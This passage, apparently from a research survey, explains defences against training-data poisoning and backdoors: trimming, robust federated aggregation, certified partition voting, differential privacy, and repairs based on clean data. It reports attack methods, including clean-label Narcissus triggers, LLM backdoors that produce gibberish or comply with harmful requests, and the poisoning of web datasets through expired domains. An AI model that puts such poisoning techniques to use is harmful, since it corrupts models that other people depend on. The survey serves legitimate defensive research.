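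Trying every possible subset $S$ would take far too long, so the method alternates between picking the $\alpha n$ examples on which the current model has the lowest loss and training a model on only those examples. Shen and Sanghavi prove that, for models that are close to linear, this brings the parameters near the correct ones if most examples are clean and $\alpha$ is below the true fraction of clean examples.

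Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 10,000 examples. A defender who keeps 97% of the data deletes 300 examples, so at least 200 poisoned examples remain. A defender who keeps 90% deletes 1,000, at least 500 of them clean. The deleted clean examples are unlikely to be a random sample, because unusual but clean examples also have a high loss.

Shen and Sanghavi measured the harm from dropping too much training data, using a small set of handwritten digits in which all mislabelled images of a given digit had the same wrong label.

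| Share of labels that were correct | Accuracy without trimming | Keeping 5 points less than that share | 10 points less | 15 points less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, even a poor guess was much better than no defence, but when only 10% were wrong, dropping too many examples left the model worse than no defence. A simple outlier filter, which removes images far from the average of their class, helped much less. It reached 70.3% with 40% of the labels wrong.

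The method also worked against a backdoor that relied on 250 mislabelled images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Attack success fell from at least 96% to at most 1.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point at worst. The researchers knew how many images they had poisoned when they removed 1,000 images, or 2% of the data. At least 750 of those removed were harmless.

They suggest choosing $\alpha$ by testing several values on held-out data. That is reasonable for ordinary labelling mistakes, but it can't reveal a surviving backdoor. The defender faces the same decision with spectral signatures, because a ranking of suspicious examples doesn't show how many to delete.

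Trimming also assumes that poisoned examples are harder to learn than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues' trap for backdoors assumes they are easier to learn, and both methods worked in their designers' tests. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't be sure whether to remove the examples that are hardest to learn or those that are easiest. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that adaptive attackers have defeated methods for cleaning data, which is one reason for the interest in defences with proofs.

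### How many participants are malicious

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A single malicious participant, called Byzantine, can ruin a plain average by sending enormous numbers, so researchers have proposed many other aggregation rules. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), most of these rules assume a limit on the number of malicious participants, and that limit must be below half of all participants.

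The trimmed mean is a simple example. For each parameter, the server drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest proposed changes and averages the rest, where $\hat f$ is its guess at the number of malicious participants. Suppose seven participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 50 and 60, and the last two are malicious. The plain average is 16.5. If the server guesses one malicious participant, it keeps the 50 and gets 10.9. If it guesses two, it gets 1.1, which is close to the average of the honest proposals.

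A guess of three also gives 1.1. Guessing too high does no harm here because the honest participants nearly agree. If one of them were a children's hospital and the others treated mostly adults, the server might drop that hospital's honest changes as outliers.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that both kinds of mistake can be costly. If there are more malicious participants than the server guessed, there is no limit to how wrong the result can be. If there are $f$ malicious participants among $n$ and the guess is at least $f$, the best possible guarantee on the error is proportional to

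$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With 16 participants, none of them malicious, this fraction rises nearly twelvefold, from 1/15 for a guess of one to 7/9 for a guess of seven. The error also depends on how much the honest participants' data differ.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants. In the "uneven" columns, participants had very different mixtures of the ten classes.

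| Guess | None malicious, uneven data | None malicious, similar data | Four malicious, uneven data | Four malicious, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Guessing that there were three malicious participants when there were four left the model's accuracy little or no better than chance, which is 10%. Guessing too high lowered accuracy by only a few points when participants had similar data, but by as much as 22 points when their data were uneven. Uneven data are common in practice, since different people photograph and type different things. The malicious participants in this test only sent random numbers, so the test is weak evidence about subtler attacks.

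Some rules, such as taking the median, don't need a guess at the number of malicious participants. But the defender still has to assume that they make up fewer than half the total, and loses as much accuracy as with a cautious guess even when nobody is malicious. With 16 participants and no attack, Chen and colleagues list a bound of 7/9 for the median, the same as for a trimmed mean with a guess of seven. Other rules have lower limits. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) gives a limit of about a quarter for a rule called Bulyan, or 24 malicious participants out of 100.

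Even a correct estimate of the malicious share of all participants may not be enough, because usually only some of them take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on the malicious share in the current round. If a tenth of 100,000 phones are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, at least half of the ten will be malicious in roughly one round in 600. Some rules also lose their guarantee if too few participants take part, whatever the malicious share.

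### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence against poisoning can avoid judging individual examples altogether. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the standard method:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example can't move the others.
2. The defender trains one model on each part.
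3. Every model votes on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

A poisoned example ends up in one part, so it can spoil only one model. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ equals 1 if the rival class $c'$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the lower-numbered class.

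Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 640 for "cat", 200 for "dog" and the rest for other animals. In the worst case, each poisoned example changes a vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the 440-vote gap by two. After 220 poisoned examples, both classes have 420 votes. The answer stays "cat" with up to 220 poisoned examples if "cat" wins ties, and up to 219 if "dog" does. Altering an existing image counts as two poisoned examples, because it removes one example and adds another that may belong to a different part of the training data. The guarantee covers up to 110 altered images if "cat" wins ties, and up to 109 if "dog" does.

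The proof doesn't require clean data or a guess at the share of poisoned data, since the votes determine how much poisoning each answer can tolerate. But no answer can tolerate more than $k/2$ poisoned examples, so a defender who expects a larger attack has to split the data into more parts, which leaves less data for each model. If the defender splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts, each model learns from only 50 images, or about five per class.

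| Dataset and number of parts | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples at which half the test images are still certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Handwritten digits, 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
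| Traffic signs, 50 | About 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

An ordinary network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set can classify more than 90% of images correctly, so splitting the set into even 50 parts sacrifices a lot of accuracy. The best result for CIFAR-10 covers nine poisoned examples, or 0.018% of the training set. Using more parts raised the maximum possible guarantee, but it weakened the models and made the votes closer. The method does much better on handwritten digits because a model can learn them from 50 examples.

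*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these guarantees also cover backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison the training data for the trigger to work. They don't cover adversarial examples.

### Making better use of each part

Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping parts of the training data. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. This also counts models that first voted for a third class, which often widens the gap between the top two.

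On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 20 poisoned examples, the version with overlapping parts certified 19.9% of test images as correct. Adding the second round raised this to 22.0%. The best version certified 47.6%. It used separate parts, trained 32 models on each, averaged their scores and then held the two rounds. All three versions required 1,600 models.

Choosing the number of parts still requires some idea of the attack's size. With 250 parts and 16 models trained on each, the best version certified 39.5% of images against 20 poisoned examples and 15.0% against 60. Fifty parts can't guarantee anything against 60 poisoned examples, because an attacker who corrupts 26 parts controls the majority.

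Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the models learn from as few examples as possible. A constant factor can still be large in practice, but the result suggests defenders would gain most from models that need less data.

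Knowing more about the attack can reduce how much each model must learn from its own part of the data. If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy, so all the models can learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled collection. Levine and Feizi used this approach with 1,000 parts and reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with half of the test images still certified correct after 392 false labels. The extra protection disappears if the attacker can also add images.

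Under the same assumption, Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether so many parts are necessary. The standard proof assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, but they calculate how many it takes, which is often more. In one test on CIFAR-10, 10 parts could withstand up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 parts at the median image. The exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network, so an ordinary network may not have the same guarantee.

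Splitting works worst when labelled data are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify connected items, such as papers that cite one another. Splitting the labels into 100 parts in the simplest way cut clean accuracy to just over 20%. A method that also uses unlabelled items raised it to between 70% and 80% in most cases. When the attacker could tamper with both labels and links, only about ten parts were practical, and hardly any answers had a useful guarantee against even one change.

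*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) produces a certificate without splitting the data, and reports that this takes only about four times as much computation as ordinary training in the simplest case. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues find that guarantees from this type of method become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially when there are many classes.

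In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to a small language model that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

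Voting can also help well beyond what the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach three language models which answers people prefer. Attacks that succeeded as much as 49% of the time on a single model succeeded less than 6% of the time against a vote of 20 models. These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data, because all the models in a vote start from the same pretrained model. If someone poisoned that model's training data, all of them could share the backdoor.

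### Differential privacy as a defence

Researchers designed differential privacy to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the result, which also limits how much one poisoned record can do. Suppose $X$ and $X'$ are training sets that differ in one record, and $M$ is a training procedure that involves some randomness. As *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out, the procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if, for every set of outcomes $B$,

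$$P(M(X)\in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X')\in B) + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy instead of the size of an alteration, and smaller values mean more privacy. If $\delta$ is zero and the attacker changes $m$ records, the factor grows to $e^{m\varepsilon}$.

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misreading a particular sign, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. One poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the bound is above 100% with just one poisoned record.

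DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network privately, caps how much each example can change the model in a training step and adds noise. Both measures reduce accuracy. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing how defences interact, reports that DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records. Clean accuracy was 95.8% without private training, and it fell by up to 2.0 points when $\varepsilon$ was 8 and by 7.6 points when $\varepsilon$ was 1.

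In the example above, neither setting would guarantee any protection against 67 records. The benefit in practice can therefore be much larger than the proven benefit, but it is also less dependable. *Amulet* cites one study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the benefit entirely to the cap on each example's influence. In the second study, the useful settings provided too little privacy for a certificate. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that private training resists a few poisoned examples but fails against enough of them, as the theory predicts.

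Researchers have since tried to tighten the guarantees and cover more of a backdoor attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines private training with randomised smoothing of the input, so one certificate covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the image given to the trained model. But the defender still has to decide how many changed records the certificate should cover.

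### When a tiny share is enough

Poisoning even a tiny share of the training data may be dangerous. Earlier research on language models generally measured attacks by the percentage of data poisoned, and 0.1% of a large model's training data is more text than most attackers could realistically add. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure.

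The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, as is usual, and the two smaller sizes were also trained with varying amounts of text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times.

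The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference.

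This makes a percentage a poor basis for a defence. A developer who expected 0.1% poisoning and deleted that much of the largest model's training text would remove about 600 times as much text as the attacker wrote, even if they ranked the text perfectly. Voting would also be impractical, because to guarantee that 250 poisoned documents can't change an answer, a developer would have to train at least 500 models from scratch, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

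The 250-document result applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty code might need many more documents. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards, and the number of documents needed might not stay constant for much larger ones. The researchers assumed that the documents would reach the training set, so they didn't measure how many would get past a developer's filters. Since 100 documents were too few, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 might have stopped the attack, although the attacker could respond by writing more.

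Further training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data mixed in with the poisoned examples can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, poisoned fine-tuning data had no visible effect on its own. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model learned to answer in German when a prompt contained the trigger, and did so 72% of the time. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger from about 7% to 16%.

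Unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. Even so, a developer can't safely judge a batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, because the same examples may have a different effect in the full training set. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a related problem, that training data can pass safety checks and still make a model misaligned.

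## Needing data known to be clean

A defender who doesn't know how much of the training data is poisoned may still be able to collect a small set of unpoisoned examples. Many defences use such a set to judge the remaining data or to retrain a suspect model. But "clean" has several meanings, and a set may satisfy only some of them.

### What "clean" can mean

| Meaning | An example that fails this test |
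|---|---|
| No attacker has touched it | A photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", to which someone has added a faint pattern |
| Its label is correct | A photograph of a cat that a tired worker labelled "dog" |
| It resembles the inputs the model will receive | A studio portrait of a dog, for a model that will watch street cameras |
| A person has inspected it and found no fault | A genuine photograph that nobody has looked at |

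Defences against backdoors mainly need the first kind of cleanness, and defences against false labels need the second. The third matters whenever the defender retrains a model, because training on unrepresentative examples makes it worse at everything else. Inspection only provides evidence of the other kinds, and clean-label attacks show how weak that evidence can be. In the Narcissus attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to photographs of dogs but leaves the label "dog" in place, so someone inspecting the training data sees correctly labelled dogs. The trained model then classifies any image with the pattern as a dog.

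In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how many poisoned images human inspectors miss. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector saw the images and labels of one set and marked the images that looked tampered with or wrongly labelled. When the attack had changed labels, inspectors missed only about a tenth of the poisoned images. When it had changed only the pictures, they missed more than 86%, while someone flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%. The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images.

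Inspection therefore barely lowers the share of poisoned images in a set that contains a clean-label attack. Of 100 poisoned and 900 clean images, about 86 poisoned and 818 clean ones would pass, so the poisoned share would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. For attacks that change both the image and its label, it would fall to about 1.3%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and inspectors might do better with large photographs. In addition, three of the five clean-label attacks were versions of Narcissus, which several of the same researchers had designed to be hard to see.

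### Repairing a model with a small clean set

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the suspect model a little longer on clean examples, hoping to remove the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why this can fail. Suppose the network's units replace negative numbers with zero, and one of them computes about $-2$ for every ordinary road sign and $+3$ for a sign with the attacker's sticker. On clean data this unit always outputs zero, so slightly changing its parameters doesn't affect the loss. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the unit unchanged, and it still responds to the sticker.

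To remove a backdoor by pruning, the defender runs clean examples through the model, records each unit's average output, and deletes units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean examples has dropped by a chosen amount, such as 4%. This completely disabled a backdoor in a face-recognition model and cut attack success on a speech model from 77% to 13%. But an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same units as the ordinary task. With such a backdoor in the face model, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning disabled the backdoor.

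Fine-tuning works better against that second attacker, because clean examples activate the shared units, which lets training change them. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Task and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attacker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
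| Speech, ordinary attacker | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary attacker | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Road signs, attacker expects pruning | 90% | 42% | 37% |

The combination reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Results were weakest on road signs, where the attacker had the easier goal of causing any mistake rather than a particular one.

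Neural attention distillation (NAD), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, uses the clean set twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspicious model, which becomes the teacher. The original model, the student, then trains on the same clean examples to give the right labels and also to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher. At a given layer, let $F_i$ be the grid of outputs from the $i$-th filter. The method adds up their squares to make a map of where the network responds most strongly:

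$$A(F) = \sum_i |F_i|^2$$

The training loss is the usual loss on the labels plus $\beta$ times the distance between the teacher's and student's maps, summed over several layers. The maps are first scaled to the same overall size.

With 5% of the training data, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the average success of six attacks fell from 99% to 7%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37%, so the student was typically much cleaner than a fine-tuned teacher. Pruning followed by fine-tuning did worst, at 67%. Li and colleagues suspect this was because their network's last convolutional layer had so few units that the backdoor and the ordinary task shared them. They chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

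### How much clean data the methods assume

The 5% that NAD used is a common assumption, but the amount varies widely. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that assume 100 clean examples, others that assume 1,000, and one, De-Pois, that assumes 20% of the training data, which would be 10,000 images on CIFAR-10.

Defences usually weaken when they have less clean data. With clean data equal to 20% of the training set, NAD reduced attack success almost to zero. When De-Pois's clean data dropped from 20% to 0.5%, its accuracy at spotting poisoned examples fell from about 0.9 to 0.7. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples it found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, fell by the same amount.

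Some newer methods need only ten clean examples per class, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, 2023) sorts the training data into a clean pool and a polluted pool and keeps updating both during training. Poisoned examples can be either easier or harder to learn than clean ones, a problem that other defences leave unsolved. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses its ten clean examples per class to solve it.

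Guo and colleagues find that a model learns a strong backdoor before the ordinary task and a weak one after it, so they apply two checks. First, they average the internal representations of the ten clean examples in each class into a prototype, and train on an example only if its label matches the class of the nearest prototype. This catches weak backdoors with false labels, because the model already recognises the real object. Strong backdoors pass this check but lie far from the clean examples in the model's internal representation, so the second check finds these distant examples and makes the model unlearn them. Against three attacks, clean accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success below 10%. Every earlier defence in the comparison let at least one attack succeed more than 60% of the time. Training took about 15% longer than usual.

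### When the clean set is contaminated

With so few examples, each one has a lot of influence. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned examples into the supposedly clean sets of five defences.

| Defence and its purpose | Poisoned examples in the set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3% found |
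| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.63 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | 19% attack success | 63% attack success |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | 13% attack success | 82% attack success |
| MW-Net, trains despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91% accuracy | 82% accuracy |

The paper's abstract says that all five methods deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination, but only I-BAU's set was less than 1% contaminated. MW-Net still beat ordinary training, which reached 70%, even though a fifth of MW-Net's reference labels were wrong. Contamination is most dangerous for detectors and some repairs.

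I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both reconstruct a trigger, add it to some of the clean images and retrain the model on the correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Any poisoned images in the supposedly clean set strengthen that link again. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images are enough to cancel the benefit. Inspecting the set would not reliably protect I-BAU, since even attacks that change labels, which are easier to detect, left about 1.3% contamination after inspection.

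### Extracting a clean subset from poisoned data

A defender with no trusted source could try to find clean examples inside the poisoned dataset. This is easier than finding all the poisoned ones, because a few hundred examples are often enough and the defender can ignore doubtful cases. But ordinary outlier detection is poor at it. Zeng and colleagues used five such methods to choose the 100 most normal-looking images of each class. When the Narcissus attack had poisoned 10% of the dog images, one method chose 100 poisoned images, while a random choice would have included about ten. This method looked for images close to a typical dog reconstructed from the poisoned model, and the reconstruction probably contained the attacker's pattern.

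Their own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It looks for the split of the dataset that makes this gap as large as possible. If $B$ is the part used for training and $z_i$ is an example with its label, the ideal split solves

$$\max_B \sum_{i \notin B} L(\theta_B, z_i) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_B = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in B} L(\theta, z_i)$$

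$B$ must contain equal numbers from each class and at least half of the data, which assumes that most examples are clean. Suppose ten images include two cats labelled "dog". A model trained on the eight correctly labelled images will have a high loss on the other two. If the training images include the two mislabelled ones, the model learns some of the error, and its loss on the images left out is usually lower.

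Nobody can try every split of 50,000 images, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

1. It trains a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. During a second pass, it also trains a small network that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss. High weights mark examples for the training part.
3. It repeats this with different random choices to produce five pairs of networks, and each pair scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images.
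4. It averages the weights and keeps the highest-ranked images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose were poisoned under any of twelve attacks. Choosing them took about 500 seconds, while three of the outlier methods first needed a full model, which took over 5,400 seconds to train. One attack on a road-sign model succeeded 97% of the time. The defence I-BAU cut this to 11% with Meta-Sift's images and 13% with images known to be clean, but left it at 97% with randomly chosen ones.

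Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough for most repairs but not for training a good model from scratch. Its ranking is less useful for finding poisoned data. When Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from a poisoned CIFAR-10 set, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. A model trained on cats without hats would presumably recognise a cat in a red hat, so Meta-Sift would be unlikely to reject that image even if an attacker had added the hat. In a large comparison by Abad and colleagues, Meta-Sift was effective on one image collection but ruined accuracy on another.

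Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, get a second opinion from CLIP, a public model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP can label pictures for a new task without further training, by choosing the class name that fits best. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the method computes

$$S_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

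once with CLIP's probabilities and once with those of the suspicious model after five passes through the data. If CLIP gives the label "cat" a probability of 1%, the score is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. A high CLIP score suggests a false label. A very low score from the suspicious model suggests a clean-label attack, because a trigger makes the model unusually sure of the correct label.

The method treats an image as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% of CLIP scores nor the lowest 20% of the suspicious model's scores, and as poisoned if it is in the extreme 10% on either score. It then retrains the model on the clean images and makes it unlearn the given labels of the poisoned ones, using CLIP's predictions as a guide to what those images really show.

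Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Four repair methods that were given genuinely clean data, equal to 5% of the training set, left average attack success between 12% and 55%. The clean-label attacks in this test used a poisoning rate of 50%, which must mean 50% of the target class. Such heavy poisoning is probably easier to notice than lighter poisoning.

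The method also depends on CLIP being able to classify the images accurately. CLIP classified only 13% of house-number photographs correctly, little better than guessing among ten digits, and one of three attacks still succeeded every time. Specialised images such as microscope slides could cause the same problem.

Xu and colleagues' copy of CLIP was trained on two billion pictures and captions collected from the web, so someone could have poisoned it too. They tested versions of CLIP with a backdoor, including one with the same trigger and target as the suspicious model. Attack success stayed below 1%, because the suspicious model's scores still revealed the trigger. All these tests used the simple BadNets patch, so a subtler attack on both models might still work.

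### Replacing clean data with something else

SAGE, which Han and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop, needs very few verified examples, but some of them must be poisoned. In the standard setting for CIFAR-10, the defender has two clean examples from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, measures how similar two pictures are. Each training example $i$ then gets a score

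$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes the training example if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones. The difference of 0.3 makes each poisoned example count $e^{3.9} \approx 49$ times as much as a clean one. The score is $98/(98+20) \approx 0.83$, so SAGE deletes the image. If the similarity to the clean examples were 0.8, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

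Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and deleted no more than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. It cut Narcissus's success rate from 91% to 13%, but the other three still worked 27% to 46% of the time. SAGE also wrongly deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200, when its clean examples didn't cover the classes evenly.

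Two confirmed poisoned examples may be hard to get. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two, and would need to be much better at spotting them than the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study. The requirement suits a company that is investigating an attack and has already found some of the attacker's files. The method also assumes that the remaining poisoned examples resemble those two, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make them more varied. They didn't test what happens if one of the "clean" examples is really poisoned. CIFAR-100, with its 50,000 training images, also has to be trustworthy.

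A company that offers to repair other people's language models usually can't see their data. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen earlier repair methods, ten of which need clean data from the task the model performs. The paper's own method, ProtoPurify, replaces the clean data with models that the repair service makes itself. As in Li and Kim's method, the service trains pairs of models, one with an invented backdoor and one without, and subtracts one model's parameters from the other's. It combines these differences into several prototypes and picks the one most similar to the changes in the customer's model. It then weakens the parts of those changes that match the prototype, mainly in the later layers.

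ProtoPurify cut attack success to below 10% across six kinds of attack and lowered ordinary performance by less than 3%. The service still needs clean data to train its own pairs, but the data don't have to come from the customer, and it can reuse the prototypes for many models. Like Li and Kim's method, ProtoPurify assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the invented ones. The service also needs to know how the customer's model differs from its base model. A backdoor already in the base model would not show up in that difference.

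*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a backdoor detection method that uses no examples, clean or poisoned. An image classifier has a large part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a small final part, the head, that turns those numbers into a class. HTell feeds random numbers into the head and measures how strongly each class responds. In a normal head, the responses should be spread fairly evenly across the classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of numbers that lead to the attacker's class, so that class gets far more than its share of the response.

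Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored image classifiers and over 700 clean ones. It caught 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. At that speed, a website that hosts models could check every upload. But if 100 of 10,000 uploads had backdoors, HTell would flag about 99 of them and about 210 clean ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. Instead of clean data, HTell relies on prior knowledge, in this case the assumption that a backdoor enlarges the target class's range. It also only detects backdoors, and repairing a model would probably still require clean data.

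### Data and models that nobody can vouch for

Web-scale datasets are too large to check by hand. LAION-400M, a public collection used to train image models, lists about 400 million captioned pictures. At five seconds per picture, one person would need about 280 working years to check them all, and the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most clean-label poison. Han and colleagues recount that Nicholas Carlini and co-workers showed how someone could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired web domains that it linked to. For language models, the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

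A small clean sample may be easier to get from such a collection than these figures suggest. If 0.01% of the pictures are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. But the defender doesn't know the rate, and an attacker may have concentrated the poisoned pictures on one subject. A thousand examples also can't cover everything a general-purpose model can do, so a repair based on them may damage its other abilities.

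Someone who downloads a finished model has even less information to work with. A hospital, for example, may have scans that suit its own purpose and be fairly sure that nobody has tampered with them, but the scans can still differ a lot from the model's training data.

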